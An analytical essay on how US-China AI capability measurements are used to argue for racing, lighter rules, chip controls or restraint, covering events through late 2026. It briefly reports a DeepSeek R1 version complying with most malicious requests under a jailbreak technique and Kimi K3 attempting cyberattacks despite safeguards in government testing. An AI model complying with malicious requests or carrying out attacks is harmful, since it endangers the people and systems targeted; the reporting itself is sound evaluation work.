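# AI Capability Trends as Arguments for Racing or for Restraint

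## What the measurements are and how they entered policy

AI capability trends are measurements of how well AI systems perform, how fast they improve and how much they cost to build and run. The gap between the best American and the best Chinese models gets outsized attention in policy debate. In the United States, Europe and China, some people cite that gap, along with falling prices and the strong scores of freely downloadable Chinese models, to argue for more spending, tighter limits on chip sales and lighter regulation. Others conclude from the same numbers that AI development should slow down.

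### Benchmarks, gaps and prices

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. GPQA Diamond, for example, consists of doctoral-level science questions, and a model's score is the share it answers correctly. Once the best models score near the maximum, a benchmark no longer separates them, which researchers call benchmark saturation. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), which evaluates AI models for the US government, ran GPQA Diamond on several models in spring 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96 percent, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 91, and V4 Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, scored 90.

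Arena, by contrast, is a website where visitors see two anonymous answers to the same prompt and vote for the better one. Its operators turn the votes into ratings like the Elo ratings of chess players, in which only the differences between ratings are meaningful. The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), gives the top American model a rating of 1,503 in March 2026 and the top Chinese model 1,464. Under the standard Elo formula, a 39-point lead means that voters would prefer the American model's answer about 56 times in 100.

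Any single test is narrow, so several organisations combine many tests into one scale. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, does this with its *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI). CAISI builds its own scale with a method inspired by item response theory (IRT), which estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions together.

A capability gap is the difference between the best models of two countries or groups, measured in points or in months. Points can be compared only within one edition of a scale. In July 2026, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 57 on the Intelligence Index of the testing company Artificial Analysis (*Kimi K3*, 2026). By October, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) listed the same model at 44 in a table taken from Artificial Analysis, presumably because the company had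 revised the index.

A lag in months is the time between the leader reaching a capability level and the follower reaching it. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier, and used that interval as its estimate of the lag. If the leader speeds up, the gap in points grows even if the follower stays exactly eight months behind.

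A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability yet reached, so a model can lose the label as better ones appear. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters (the numbers that training sets, also called weights) anyone can download and run. Companies often call such models "open source". Developers cannot take back weights they have released. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and sells access to the model. Leading American models are mostly closed and China is strong in open ones, so people easily confuse the gap between the countries with the gap between closed and open models. The two gaps differed in March 2026, when the best open-weight model on Arena, the Chinese GLM-5, stood ten points below the best Chinese model overall, which was closed.

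Developers charge per token, a fragment of a word, but the price that matters in policy arguments is that of a given capability, or what it costs to get work of a certain standard done. Token prices alone don't determine this, since models differ in how many tokens they use. DeepSeek charges more than twice as much per million input tokens for V4 Pro as OpenAI does for GPT-5.4 mini, a model of similar ability, but less for output tokens. When CAISI compared the total cost of solving the same tasks, V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with results ranging from 53 percent cheaper to 41 percent more expensive. Artificial Analysis found that another Chinese model, Kimi K3, cost more to run than Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on a benchmark of office work.

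Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. More compute has generally produced better models, and some laws apply only to models trained with more than a set number of operations, called a compute threshold. Chinese developers have much less compute than American ones. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) did together, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Part of the reason for the gap is export controls, which are legal limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to certain countries.

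### Racing and restraint

Racing is policy that aims to reach higher capability before a rival and puts speed ahead of precaution. Its supporters call for more investment, stricter chip controls and lighter domestic rules. The investment would pay for data centres, new models, and efforts to get businesses and governments to use them. Stricter chip controls are meant to slow Chinese developers and would not speed up American ones. Lighter rules would let American developers spend less time on tests, reports and approvals.

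These demands don't have to go together. Export controls themselves restrict American companies and cost them sales, and a legislator could vote for both strict chip controls and a strict safety law. Even people who agree that the United States is in a contest have different priorities. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026), three of the think tank's fellows responded to the same Chinese model. Chris McGuire wanted Washington to close the loopholes in its chip controls, and thought this would produce a lead of years. Michael Horowitz thought the more important contest was over adoption, where a cheap second-best model can win. Jessica Brandt proposed sanctions on firms that practise unauthorised distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another.

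A small gap is a fairly direct argument for spending more, but its implications for chip controls are ambiguous. The gap shrank while the controls were in force, and that alone doesn't show whether they failed or kept the gap from vanishing.

Restraint, or pacing, is policy that slows capability growth so that safety work and oversight can keep up. Proposals range from mandatory testing before release to limits that several countries would accept together. Chip controls don't fit neatly in this category either. A supporter of pacing may want them because they slow capability growth, but they do so in only one country.

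### The perceived gap, 2022 to 2026

The United States introduced its first controls on advanced chips in October 2022, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, recalls that some experts then put the United States three years or more ahead. In China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), Zhang Yaqin, founding dean of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research, similarly recalls that China was two to three years behind before DeepSeek's rise. Arena ratings from the time fit a large lead. Fortune (2026) noted that in May 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4 had more than 1,300 points and the best Chinese model had fewer than 1,000. A model with a 300-point lead wins about 85 of every 100 votes against the lower-rated model.

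Still, the early estimates look too high. Epoch AI found that since 2023 Chinese models have trailed American ones on its index by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months.

DeepSeek's release of R1 on 20 January 2025 changed minds. R1 is an open-weight model that reasons through a problem before it answers. DeepSeek, which had grown out of a side project at a hedge fund, trained that ability by reinforcement learning. The model produced groups of answers, and the training method compared them against preset rules, without needing labelled data or a second model to act as critic. R1 did well against systems that had cost far more to develop. By February it scored 1,400 on Arena, five points behind OpenAI's o1.

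Investors reacted before policymakers did, worried that more efficient training would undercut existing business models. Major US technology stocks temporarily lost over a trillion dollars in value, according to Stanford HAI. President Donald Trump called the release a wake-up call for American industry. In Washington, estimates of the lead shrank from years to months, and officials and analysts began to take seriously the idea that China could overtake Western models cheaply.

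R1 showed only that a Chinese model could nearly match an American one in the votes of people comparing chat answers on one website. On Epoch AI's broader index, no Chinese model of the period came within four months of the frontier. But R1 established the expectation that any Chinese release might reach parity, and commentators have measured later models against it ever since.

DeepSeek V4, released in April 2026, was the first big test of that expectation, and the reaction was muted. DeepSeek wrote that V4 trailed the best models by about three to six months. McGuire, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, cited this and other estimates of about seven months, and concluded that the American lead was holding and that chip controls were working. Political attention had also shifted to a new grievance, distillation. The day before the release, the White House had accused Chinese actors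 of distilling American models on an industrial scale.

The mood changed again within weeks. According to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm, calculated that the performance gap between US and Chinese AI was 9 percent in May and a record-low 6 percent in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. The June figure came after Z.ai's GLM-5.2 topped a ranking for coding by AI agents.

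In mid-July, Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. The company's announcement described it as an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters and frontier performance. It entered the Artificial Analysis ranking third, behind one model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. Chow wrote that the American lead had seemingly shrunk "from months to weeks for the first time". He described policymakers in Washington as unsure how tightly to guard access to American frontier models, whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models at home, and how to get other countries to adopt American technology.

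The gap was longer than "weeks". The same testing company judged K3 comparable overall to GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had announced in April, about three months earlier. The gap in cyberattack skills was far larger. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported a British-American evaluation in which K3 scored 32.2 percent, against an average of 76.2 percent for top US models. K3 had also dropped from third place to ninth by mid-September as American companies released new models, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026), in which Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University called the gap "narrow and fragile".

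Reports that autumn were mixed. In early October, after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September, Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at around 3 percent, another record low. Zhang, in the same China Daily article, estimated it at two to three months. Franzen reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot launched later in October, came fourth on the Intelligence Index at half the listed price of Claude Opus 5.5.

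A US rule that took effect on 19 November uses licence requirements to restrict Chinese companies' use of large amounts of advanced American computing power in data centres abroad. The companies had used these data centres to access Nvidia's chips without importing them. A week later, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cited people familiar with the companies, who said Z.ai had missed the planned November release of its next flagship model, partly because American companies had become better at blocking distillation. The chip rule could delay the launch into 2027, they said, and Moonshot expected the usual six months between its major releases to stretch to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) raised the possibility of a lag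 of up to nine months.

Estimates of the gap from the same autumn were 3 percent, two to three months, and a possible nine months. The 3 percent is a comparison of existing scores, while the nine months is a forecast of what new restrictions might do. Public debate seldom distinguishes between the two. At the end of November, *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) still described much of the ongoing commentary as an argument over whether to measure the gap in weeks or months.

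### Two answers from the same spring

The clearest case of the difficulty came in spring 2026, when the American public received two conflicting assessments within three weeks. In mid-April, Stanford HAI wrote that the performance gap between American and Chinese models had "effectively closed", based on the 39-point difference on Arena, or 2.7 percent. On 1 May, CAISI, a government agency, reported an American lead of about eight months over the model it considered the most capable Chinese one it had tested.

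Caixin's *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) immediately brought the phrase to readers of the Chinese business press, and China Daily was still quoting it in October. American advocates of export controls could cite China's lag, measured in months, as evidence that the existing controls were working.

But supporters of racing and supporters of restraint can each use either figure. If the gap has closed, those who favor racing can call for more money and fewer rules because the lead is gone, while those who favor restraint can answer that years of racing have produced no lasting lead and that the two countries should agree on limits. If the gap is eight months, those who favor racing can ask for tighter chip controls to widen it, and those who favor restraint can propose spending some of those months on safety.

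## The case for faster building under lighter US rules

People who want faster building and lighter rules argue that the American lead is small enough to lose, and that rules slow American developers and give Chinese developers time to catch up. They also argue that a Chinese lead would do more harm than the accidents and misuse that the rules address. David Sacks, a technology investor and former White House "AI czar", has made this case for more than a year. In *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China* (Fox Business, June 2026), he said that "every month counts" because the lead is six to nine months.

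A year earlier, in June 2025, Sacks had told technology leaders that China was perhaps three to six months behind, according to the trade publication CIO Dive. The White House later explained, according to TrendForce's *China Just 3-6 Months Behind US in AI Models*, that he meant models only, and that Chinese chips were one to two years behind. His estimate of the lead later grew, but his advice stayed the same. That is defensible, because a delay of several months would matter with either estimate. But a better measurement of the gap probably wouldn't change the advice much.

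### OpenAI's submission and the AI Action Plan

In March 2025, when the White House was collecting ideas for a national AI plan, Lehane (2025), OpenAI's vice president for global affairs, submitted the company's proposals. He wrote that DeepSeek had shown that the American lead "is not wide and is narrowing", but he did not quantify it. His evidence was DeepSeek's R1 model, which he rated as at best equal to several American models but considered a useful gauge of the competition.

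The numbers in Lehane's letter describe AI progress in general, not China's position. He wrote that the cost of using a given level of capability falls about tenfold every 12 months, and that lower prices lead to much more use. As an example, he cited the price per token, which fell 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024, much faster than tenfold a year. He also wrote that computers once took about 20 years to beat humans on a new benchmark and now take one or two. Lehane saw these trends as reasons to invest, since more resources predictably produce better models and cheaper models attract more users.

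Lehane argued that the 781 AI-related bills American states had introduced that year would benefit Chinese developers, because officials can enforce such laws more easily against American companies. He proposed a voluntary partnership with the Commerce Department. Companies would share what they learned about risks and let federal agencies test their models. In return, they would get protection from liability, including preemption of state rules on frontier model security, meaning that federal law would override those rules. His only example of such a rule was California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed the previous September.

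Lehane also explained why he thought a Chinese lead would be worse. He wrote that the Chinese Communist Party could compel DeepSeek to manipulate its models, that Chinese law obliges the company to hand over user data, and that DeepSeek's models were more likely to explain how to commit identity fraud and other crimes. These are reasons to avoid depending on Chinese models, but they don't establish how large the risks of under-regulated American models are, which the comparison also requires.

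The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) followed in July. Its premise is that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and collect the economic and military benefits. It describes the United States as the current leader in models, computing hardware and data centre construction, but contains no measurement of the gap between American and Chinese models. It does report that other countries, including adversaries, have pulled ahead in collecting scientific data, and that American energy capacity has stagnated since the 1970s while China has rapidly built out its grid.

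OpenAI had asked for fewer rules because the US lead was shrinking. The White House was confident in that lead and wanted fewer rules in order to keep it. Under its plan, the president's budget office would work with every federal agency to find and repeal rules that unnecessarily hinder AI. Agencies would consider a state's AI laws when awarding money, and could limit funding where those laws might make it less effective. Data centres would get access to federal land and exemptions from some environmental reviews.

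The plan is more mixed than its slogan, "Build, Baby, Build!", suggests. The White House promised not to interfere with "prudent" state laws. It wanted CAISI to test frontier models for national security risks, reasoning that dangers found in American models would show what adversaries would soon have. It also saw slow adoption, rather than a shortage of good models, as the main bottleneck in large organisations. It blamed the slow adoption on both complex regulation and a lack of clear standards for governance and risk.

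### The fight over state laws

While the plan was being prepared, Republicans in Congress tried to impose a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Under the Senate version, states that enforced AI rules would have lost access to $500 million in broadband funding. Supporters of the ban said that a patchwork of state laws would hold back American firms in their competition with China. Adam Thierer, a long-standing advocate of light technology regulation, testified to the House that American developers risked being squeezed between European regulation and the "Sacramento Effect" of state mandates, which would undercut efforts to stay ahead of China.

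On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from a budget bill. Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, counted 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors among the moratorium's opponents. The opposition was less solid than the vote suggests. *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025) reports that Senator Ted Cruz had negotiated a compromise with Senator Marsha Blackburn that would have shortened the moratorium to five years and exempted child-safety laws. Blackburn backed out, and Cruz himself then voted to remove the provision.

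The opponents mostly did not dispute the China argument. Blackburn said that states had protected children and performers while Congress had failed to act. Parents whose children had died after online harms warned of companies with no accountability. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, Senator Maria Cantwell, who sponsored the amendment with Blackburn, welcomed the chance to write a federal framework that would speed up American leadership. So the 99 votes don't show that senators rejected the view that the United States is in a close race.

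President Trump then tried to reach the same end without Congress. On 11 December 2025 he signed Executive Order 14365, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The order starts from the premise that the country is racing adversaries for supremacy. It describes the problem as a patchwork of 50 regulatory regimes that makes compliance harder, "particularly for start-ups", but cites neither a capability gap nor a compliance cost.

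Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The Commerce Department was to list the most onerous laws, and those states would lose part of their remaining broadband money. Because an executive order can't by itself override valid state laws, he also told his advisers to draft a preemption bill. The bill was not to override state laws on child safety, government use of AI or data centre infrastructure, except for general permitting reforms in the last category.

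The campaign continued through 2026. At Davos in January, Sacks worried that the United States could lose the race "if we have 1,200 different AI laws in the states", Fortune (2026) reported. That figure is close to the number of proposed laws. When the moratorium failed, nearly 100 laws were in force and almost 1,000 more were pending, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*. In May, Axios' *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China* (2026) still listed the conflict between state and federal rules as unresolved, alongside CAISI's estimate of an eight-month lead. In June, Sacks was asking Congress for "one rulebook". By mid-September, lawmakers had not attempted a comprehensive AI statute, according to Garekar (2026) in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*.

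### June 2026: the government withdraws two models

Sacks warned in June that the US could lose the race if it created an "FDA for AI", an agency that approves models as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. Trump had just signed an order that, on paper, avoided this. It set up a voluntary framework under which companies could give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release, and it stated that it did not create any licensing requirement.

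On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Officials feared that users could get around the models' cybersecurity safeguards. *New Chinese AI chatbot Kimi K3 rivals US leaders in the field* (Zimmermann, 2026) reports that the government lifted the controls after Anthropic added more safeguards. The models returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare (2026) titled its article on the policy *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*.

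Anthropic lost 19 days to an order that an administration committed to speed chose to impose. If every month counts, that delay matters. Supporters of light regulation can answer that a single order about a specific danger differs from a permanent approval process for every model. Sacks, who wants government to address risks "in a targeted way", had described Mythos as being on the level of a cyber weapon.

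The distinction is fair but limited. Garekar wrote that officials had to use export-control law because the country has no AI-specific safety law. A company can't easily prepare for an order that arrives after launch under a statute written for another purpose, as it can for a published test. Lehane had complained that state liability laws create uncertainty, but improvised federal orders create it too. At about the same time, Anthropic proposed giving the government standing authority to block frontier models that failed independent safety tests, with penalties tied to a company's global revenue. American developers therefore don't all want what OpenAI asked for in 2025.

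### How officials used Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, two weeks after Fable 5 returned to the market. The next day, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) declared that America's commanding lead was gone. K3 had beaten Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's blind tests of front-end coding (building the visible part of websites). In Arena's broader text ranking, it ranked above Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and cost about 40 percent less.

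Sacks called the result concerning, and said that America was "tying itself in knots" with bans on new data centres and a push for agencies to approve models before release. "This is how you lose the AI race," he wrote, in a post that Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) described as a possible reply to Anthropic's proposal. But agencies had no such approval process. The June framework was voluntary, and apart from the order against Anthropic, the rules Sacks objected to were mostly proposals. They could slow American developers in future, but they can't explain much about a Chinese model that was already finished.

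Other people explained the same scores differently. In *Trump's AI advisor says Kimi K3 shows "how you lose the AI race."* (Constantin, 2026), the investor Vinod Khosla blamed American immigration policy. Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry, asked what a trillion dollars of American capital spending had bought when Chinese companies had spent so much less.

Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser and one of the three officials who signed the Action Plan, alleged that Moonshot had distilled Fable 5 on a large scale, an explanation unrelated to American regulation (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). The White House also said that the company had trained K3 on banned American chips in Thailand. Nvidia's chief executive disagreed (Stan, 2026, *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*). If Kratsios is right,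 K3 is an argument for guarding models and chips, which repealing state laws would not do.

When NIST, CAISI's parent agency, published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models in 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said "American AI dominates". He later stressed that another Chinese model, Kimi K3, was also behind. He had decent evidence, at least for hacking. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the British and American testing institutes asked models to build working attacks from 41 known flaws in the software that runs code in the Chrome browser. The best American models gained full control in 20 cases on average, and K3 in none. In a simulated attack on a company network that takes 32 steps to complete, K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models reached step 28.5. In a discussion at the Council on Foreign Relations, Chris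 McGuire estimated from the results that K3 was about six months behind.

The same tests also support part of Sacks's argument. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, and in one of ten tries it took over the whole simulated network. Moonshot was about to release the weights, and American regulators have no direct control over that. A model that anyone can download and that can attack weakly defended systems is better evidence than any leaderboard score that Chinese leadership would be dangerous, but it is weaker support for deregulation. Khanna (2026), a Democratic member of Congress, wrote to the Commerce Department in August that Chinese models might be only three to six months behind, the same range Sacks had used in 2025. He wanted CAISI to do more testing and to resume publishing results on how Chinese models manipulate what they tell users.

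### Do American rules slow the leading developers?

The case depends on rules slowing AI development enough to matter, and investment is one place to look for the damage. American private investment in AI reached $285.9 billion in 2025, 23 times China's $12.4 billion, according to the Stanford figures in Rogelberg (2026), *China has 'nearly erased' America's lead in AI*. Investors evidently did not expect state laws to ruin the industry.

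The ratio overstates the difference, because much Chinese funding comes from the state. Fudan University's *From Technology Race to Multidimensional Game* (2026) cites a footnote in Stanford's survey, which says that Chinese government guidance funds, which invest public money in favoured industries, deployed about $912 billion between 2000 and 2023, including an estimated $184 billion in AI. Even if all $184 billion had arrived in 2025, China's total for that year would have been $196 billion, about a third below American private investment. The estimate stops in 2023 and doesn't cover every form of state support, so the true ratio is unknown. But the United States is well ahead in both money and computing power. It has 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country, and Chinese developers' spending on compute is a fraction of Anthropic's.

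If American developers have more money and compute but only a small lead over China, a shortage of either is unlikely to be the reason. Regulation could be, but the timing fits poorly. Trump revoked his predecessor's main AI order in January 2025, and the federal government spent the next year and a half removing rules. Bloomberg Intelligence's measure of the gap fell to 6 percent at the end of that period. Rogelberg also describes China as catching up despite "wider regulatory constraints". This suggests that something other than regulation matters more, though it doesn't prove that rules are harmless. The gap might have closed faster under stricter US rules, and Chinese rules may burden different activities.

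Direct evidence on compliance costs would settle more than these comparisons can, but the advocates offer little of it. Neither OpenAI's section on preemption nor Trump's December order contains an estimate of the money or time a developer spends complying with state laws. Both rely on counts of bills and jurisdictions. The number of bills is a poor measure of delay, since many never pass and a law on deepfakes or insurance decisions does not hold up the training of a frontier model. Some state laws do bind frontier developers directly, above a compute threshold, and an estimate of the staff hours or weeks of delay those laws cause would be far more useful than the total number of bills.

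A rule's effect also depends on what it delays. A 30-day review before release keeps a model from the public for a month, but its developer can keep using it internally and training the next one. Public rankings would show the developer losing a month of its lead, although its capability would hardly have suffered. If Chinese developers rely on distillation, as Kratsios alleges, a later American release would delay them too. A ban on a data centre is more serious because it removes computing power that the company would have used for all its work.

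The case for lighter rules is much stronger for construction than for model safety. OpenAI (2025) told the White House in October that state-by-state processes had become one of the biggest barriers to building the energy infrastructure that AI needs. Rogelberg reported that Goldman Sachs expects the American grid to become a bottleneck for AI growth, while one energy analyst said that China's spare generating capacity had never fallen below 80 percent. Permits aren't the only cause of the American bottleneck, since the grid also suffers from decades of underinvestment. Still, permitting delays plainly limit how fast the US can build power for AI, and the Action Plan's comparison of the American and Chinese grids supports this. Trump's order on state laws does little about these delays, because the preemption bill was to leave most state laws on data centres in place.

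Supporters of preemption have a good reply. They say the harm from many small rules falls on companies that never start, rather than on OpenAI or Anthropic, which can afford lawyers. A firm that sells nationwide has to read every state's law, perhaps keep different versions of its product, and then do the same for Europe. Much of this work costs the same for a firm with ten employees as for one with ten thousand. "That type of compliance regime will be hard for small companies," Sacks said in Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Czar Unsure on Targeting California* (2025). In September 2026, he accused Anthropic's chief executive of seeking rules that would hobble newer rivals.

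This reasoning is sound but incomplete. Companies that were never founded can't be counted, but there is little sign that rules are deterring founders in general. In 2025, 1,953 new AI companies received funding in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country, while states were considering hundreds of bills. Most start-ups build products on other companies' models. Rules that deter them could slow AI adoption across the economy, which the White House regards as the real bottleneck, but would have little effect on the gap between the best American and Chinese models. For companies trying to compete at the frontier, the price of computing power is a bigger obstacle than regulation.

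The reply also supports uniform rules more than light ones. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Cruz that it was "very difficult to imagine" complying with 50 sets of regulation, he was objecting to the number of separate rulebooks. A single strict federal law that overrode state laws and required safety tests of the kind Anthropic proposed would solve that problem as well as the "minimally burdensome" standard that Trump ordered his advisers to draft.

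## The case for widening the lead with chip controls, and the case against

Supporters of lighter rules want to speed up American developers, while supporters of chip controls want to slow down Chinese ones. Some supporters of chip controls, notably the leaders of Anthropic, also want American developers to be more careful. They hope a longer lead over China would give the United States time to make its own AI safe.

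### How a chip shortage becomes a lag

An AI company needs chips to train models, test training methods and serve customers. A company short of chips has to train smaller models, run fewer experiments or turn customers away. Losing customers also leaves it with less money for the next model.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave rough numbers for the value of compute in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published in January 2025, the week after DeepSeek released R1. In his illustration, a model that costs $1 million to train solves 20 percent of important coding tasks, one that costs $10 million solves 40 percent, and one that costs $100 million solves 60 percent. He guessed that more efficient methods also cut the cost of reaching a given level about fourfold a year. He argued that companies spend these savings on better models, so greater efficiency doesn't reduce the demand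 for chips.

Those figures allow a rough estimate of the lag. A Chinese developer with a tenth of the leader's compute and equally efficient methods could match the leader's current model once methods became ten times more efficient. At a fourfold improvement each year, that would take about 20 months. Halving the developer's compute would add only six months.

By the same arithmetic, the average lag of seven months that Epoch AI measured corresponds to having slightly less than half as much compute. But Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, which suggests a much larger gap. Either Chinese developers have had help that these spending figures don't include, or compute matters less than Amodei thought. Much of the dispute over chip controls is about which of these is true.

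### From DeepSeek to a lead of 12 to 24 months

Many people took R1 as a sign that the controls had failed. Amodei replied that DeepSeek had never been very short of chips. The research firm SemiAnalysis had reported that the company owned about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, worth around $1 billion. Amodei guessed this was within a factor of two or three of what the major American developers had. Some of the chips were models that Washington had not yet banned, or had banned only after Nvidia shipped them, and he thought smugglers had probably supplied others.

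He also denied that scarcity had forced DeepSeek into a breakthrough. V3, the model on which DeepSeek built R1, performed about as well as American models seven to ten months older. He calculated that, with costs falling fourfold a year and V3 roughly a factor of two behind on the cost curve, V3 would normally have cost an eighth as much to train as American models from a year before. He wrote that DeepSeek's reported $6 million was at best on that trend, since Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet for a few tens of millions.

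Amodei argued that the controls were meant to stop much larger purchases. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to arrive in 2026 or 2027 and to require millions of chips. He thought smugglers might hide $1 billion of trade but would struggle to hide $10 billion. If China couldn't get the chips, he argued, only the United States and its allies would have such systems. They might then turn a temporary lead into a lasting one, because AI would help build better AI.

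By May 2026 Anthropic wanted the United States to lead China in AI by 12 to 24 months, and its paper *2028* (2026) argued that prompt action might secure that lead. The paper asked governments to stop chip smuggling, close off Chinese developers' access to foreign data centres, tighten limits on chipmaking equipment and curb distillation. It set out two scenarios. In the first, these measures succeed and Chinese developers do not match the American models of 2028 until 2029 or 2030. In the second, they fail and Chinese models stay a few months behind, a gap China could make up for by adopting AI faster and selling it more cheaply abroad.

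Anthropic did not show how it arrived at 12 to 24 months, but it cited a study estimating that, under stricter controls, the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. An elevenfold gap implies a lag of about 21 months if efficiency improves fourfold a year, and a little over 12 months if it improves tenfold. The range is plausible if compute is what holds Chinese developers back. But national totals don't determine the size of the largest training run. Beijing could concentrate its scarce chips in one or two companies, which would shorten the lag at the frontier but leave other Chinese developers with less compute.

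Anthropic argued that the effect would also compound. Finding better methods requires experiments that use compute, so a company with fewer chips improves its methods more slowly. As AI models do more of the research, a company with more chips can also run more of these AI researchers. Anthropic has a commercial interest in chip controls because its models compete with those of the companies it wants to constrain.

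### Spending the lead on safety

Amodei had spent years warning about a race, but in an interview with Schneider (2025), host of the ChinaTalk podcast, he explained why he wanted the United States to have a longer lead. He called one objection to American safety laws, that they would let China jump ahead, "absolutely correct". Building faster would preserve the lead but leave less time to be careful. He thought chip controls would ease this trade-off by slowing China. With a two-year lead, the United States could perhaps spend six months making its systems safe and still be ahead. He added that the plan might be futile.

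He preferred this to relying on an agreement with Beijing. He told Schneider that one law can bind all American developers, but no authority can bind both governments. He thought agreements might make things ten percent safer, which made them worth having. But he thought getting two rival powers to stop would require far better evidence of danger than existed, and he told advocates of a pause that producing it should be their main task.

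In its 2026 paper, Anthropic argued that a close race would push companies to release models without prudent testing and make governments reluctant to regulate for fear of falling behind. It noted that only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. It also cited CAISI's finding that a version of DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94 percent of malicious requests under a common technique for getting around safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models. This is good evidence that Chinese safeguards were weaker, but it does little to show that close competition was the cause, since the American developers were in the same race and did far better.

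The plan also requires American companies to use the lead to slow down. A company that pauses for six months falls behind its American competitors, which chip controls do not slow. A law would have to hold them all back together, and many of the politicians who want a longer lead oppose such a law. In the favourable scenario for 2028 in Anthropic's paper, the lead is 12 to 24 months "and the lead is growing", which one would not expect if the United States were using it to slow down. The company described those months as breathing room for democracies to set rules, but the paper does not propose slowing down. Anthropic later proposed letting the government block models that fail safety tests, which would partly fill this gap.

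Even with such a law, the size of the lead matters a great deal. Six months of extra safety work would cut an eight-month lead to two months, but a 24-month lead only to 18. Amodei's reasoning therefore supports tighter controls now and more caution later, but it gives little guidance if the United States fails to get the longer lead.

### Nvidia's case for selling

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, thinks chip bans strengthen the Chinese chip industry. According to ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026), he told analysts in 2025 that China's $50 billion AI market was "effectively closed to U.S. industry". He argued that Chinese companies would depend on American technology if Nvidia could sell there, and that without it, Chinese chipmakers would have to innovate and would become stronger competitors abroad.

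In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, his Senate testimony of 3 December, Huang (2026) said that America should get the most advanced chips first and have access to more of them than any other country. He also wants the rest of the world to build its AI infrastructure on American technology. Selling older chips to China while reserving the newest for American buyers would meet both aims.

The record since 2022 offers some support for the case against chip controls. Estimates of the American lead have shrunk from years to months while the controls have been in force. Chinese developers have learned to get good results from fewer and slower chips, a skill they will keep if they later obtain better ones. Huawei has faced less competition from Nvidia in China, and can use its revenue there to improve its chips and software. If it sells data centres abroad, American controls will not reach its customers.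 Washington would also lose leverage over China if China no longer needed American chips, because threatening to cut off the supply would have little effect.

Amodei concedes part of this. He told Schneider that China would probably catch up in chips over 10 to 15 years, but he expected the decisive period to fall between 2026 and 2030, which made the later date "almost irrelevant". If he is right about the timing, helping Huawei in the 2030s is an acceptable drawback of the controls. But this reply is in some tension with Anthropic's 2026 paper, which rejects the image of a race with a finish line and describes an ongoing contest. The state of the Chinese chip industry in 2035 would matter in such a contest.

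Nvidia's financial interest is at least as clear as Anthropic's. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) cites a forecast by the investment bank Jefferies that the controls introduced in November could reduce the company's data-centre revenue by between $44 billion and $62 billion next year.

### The H20 and H200 reversals

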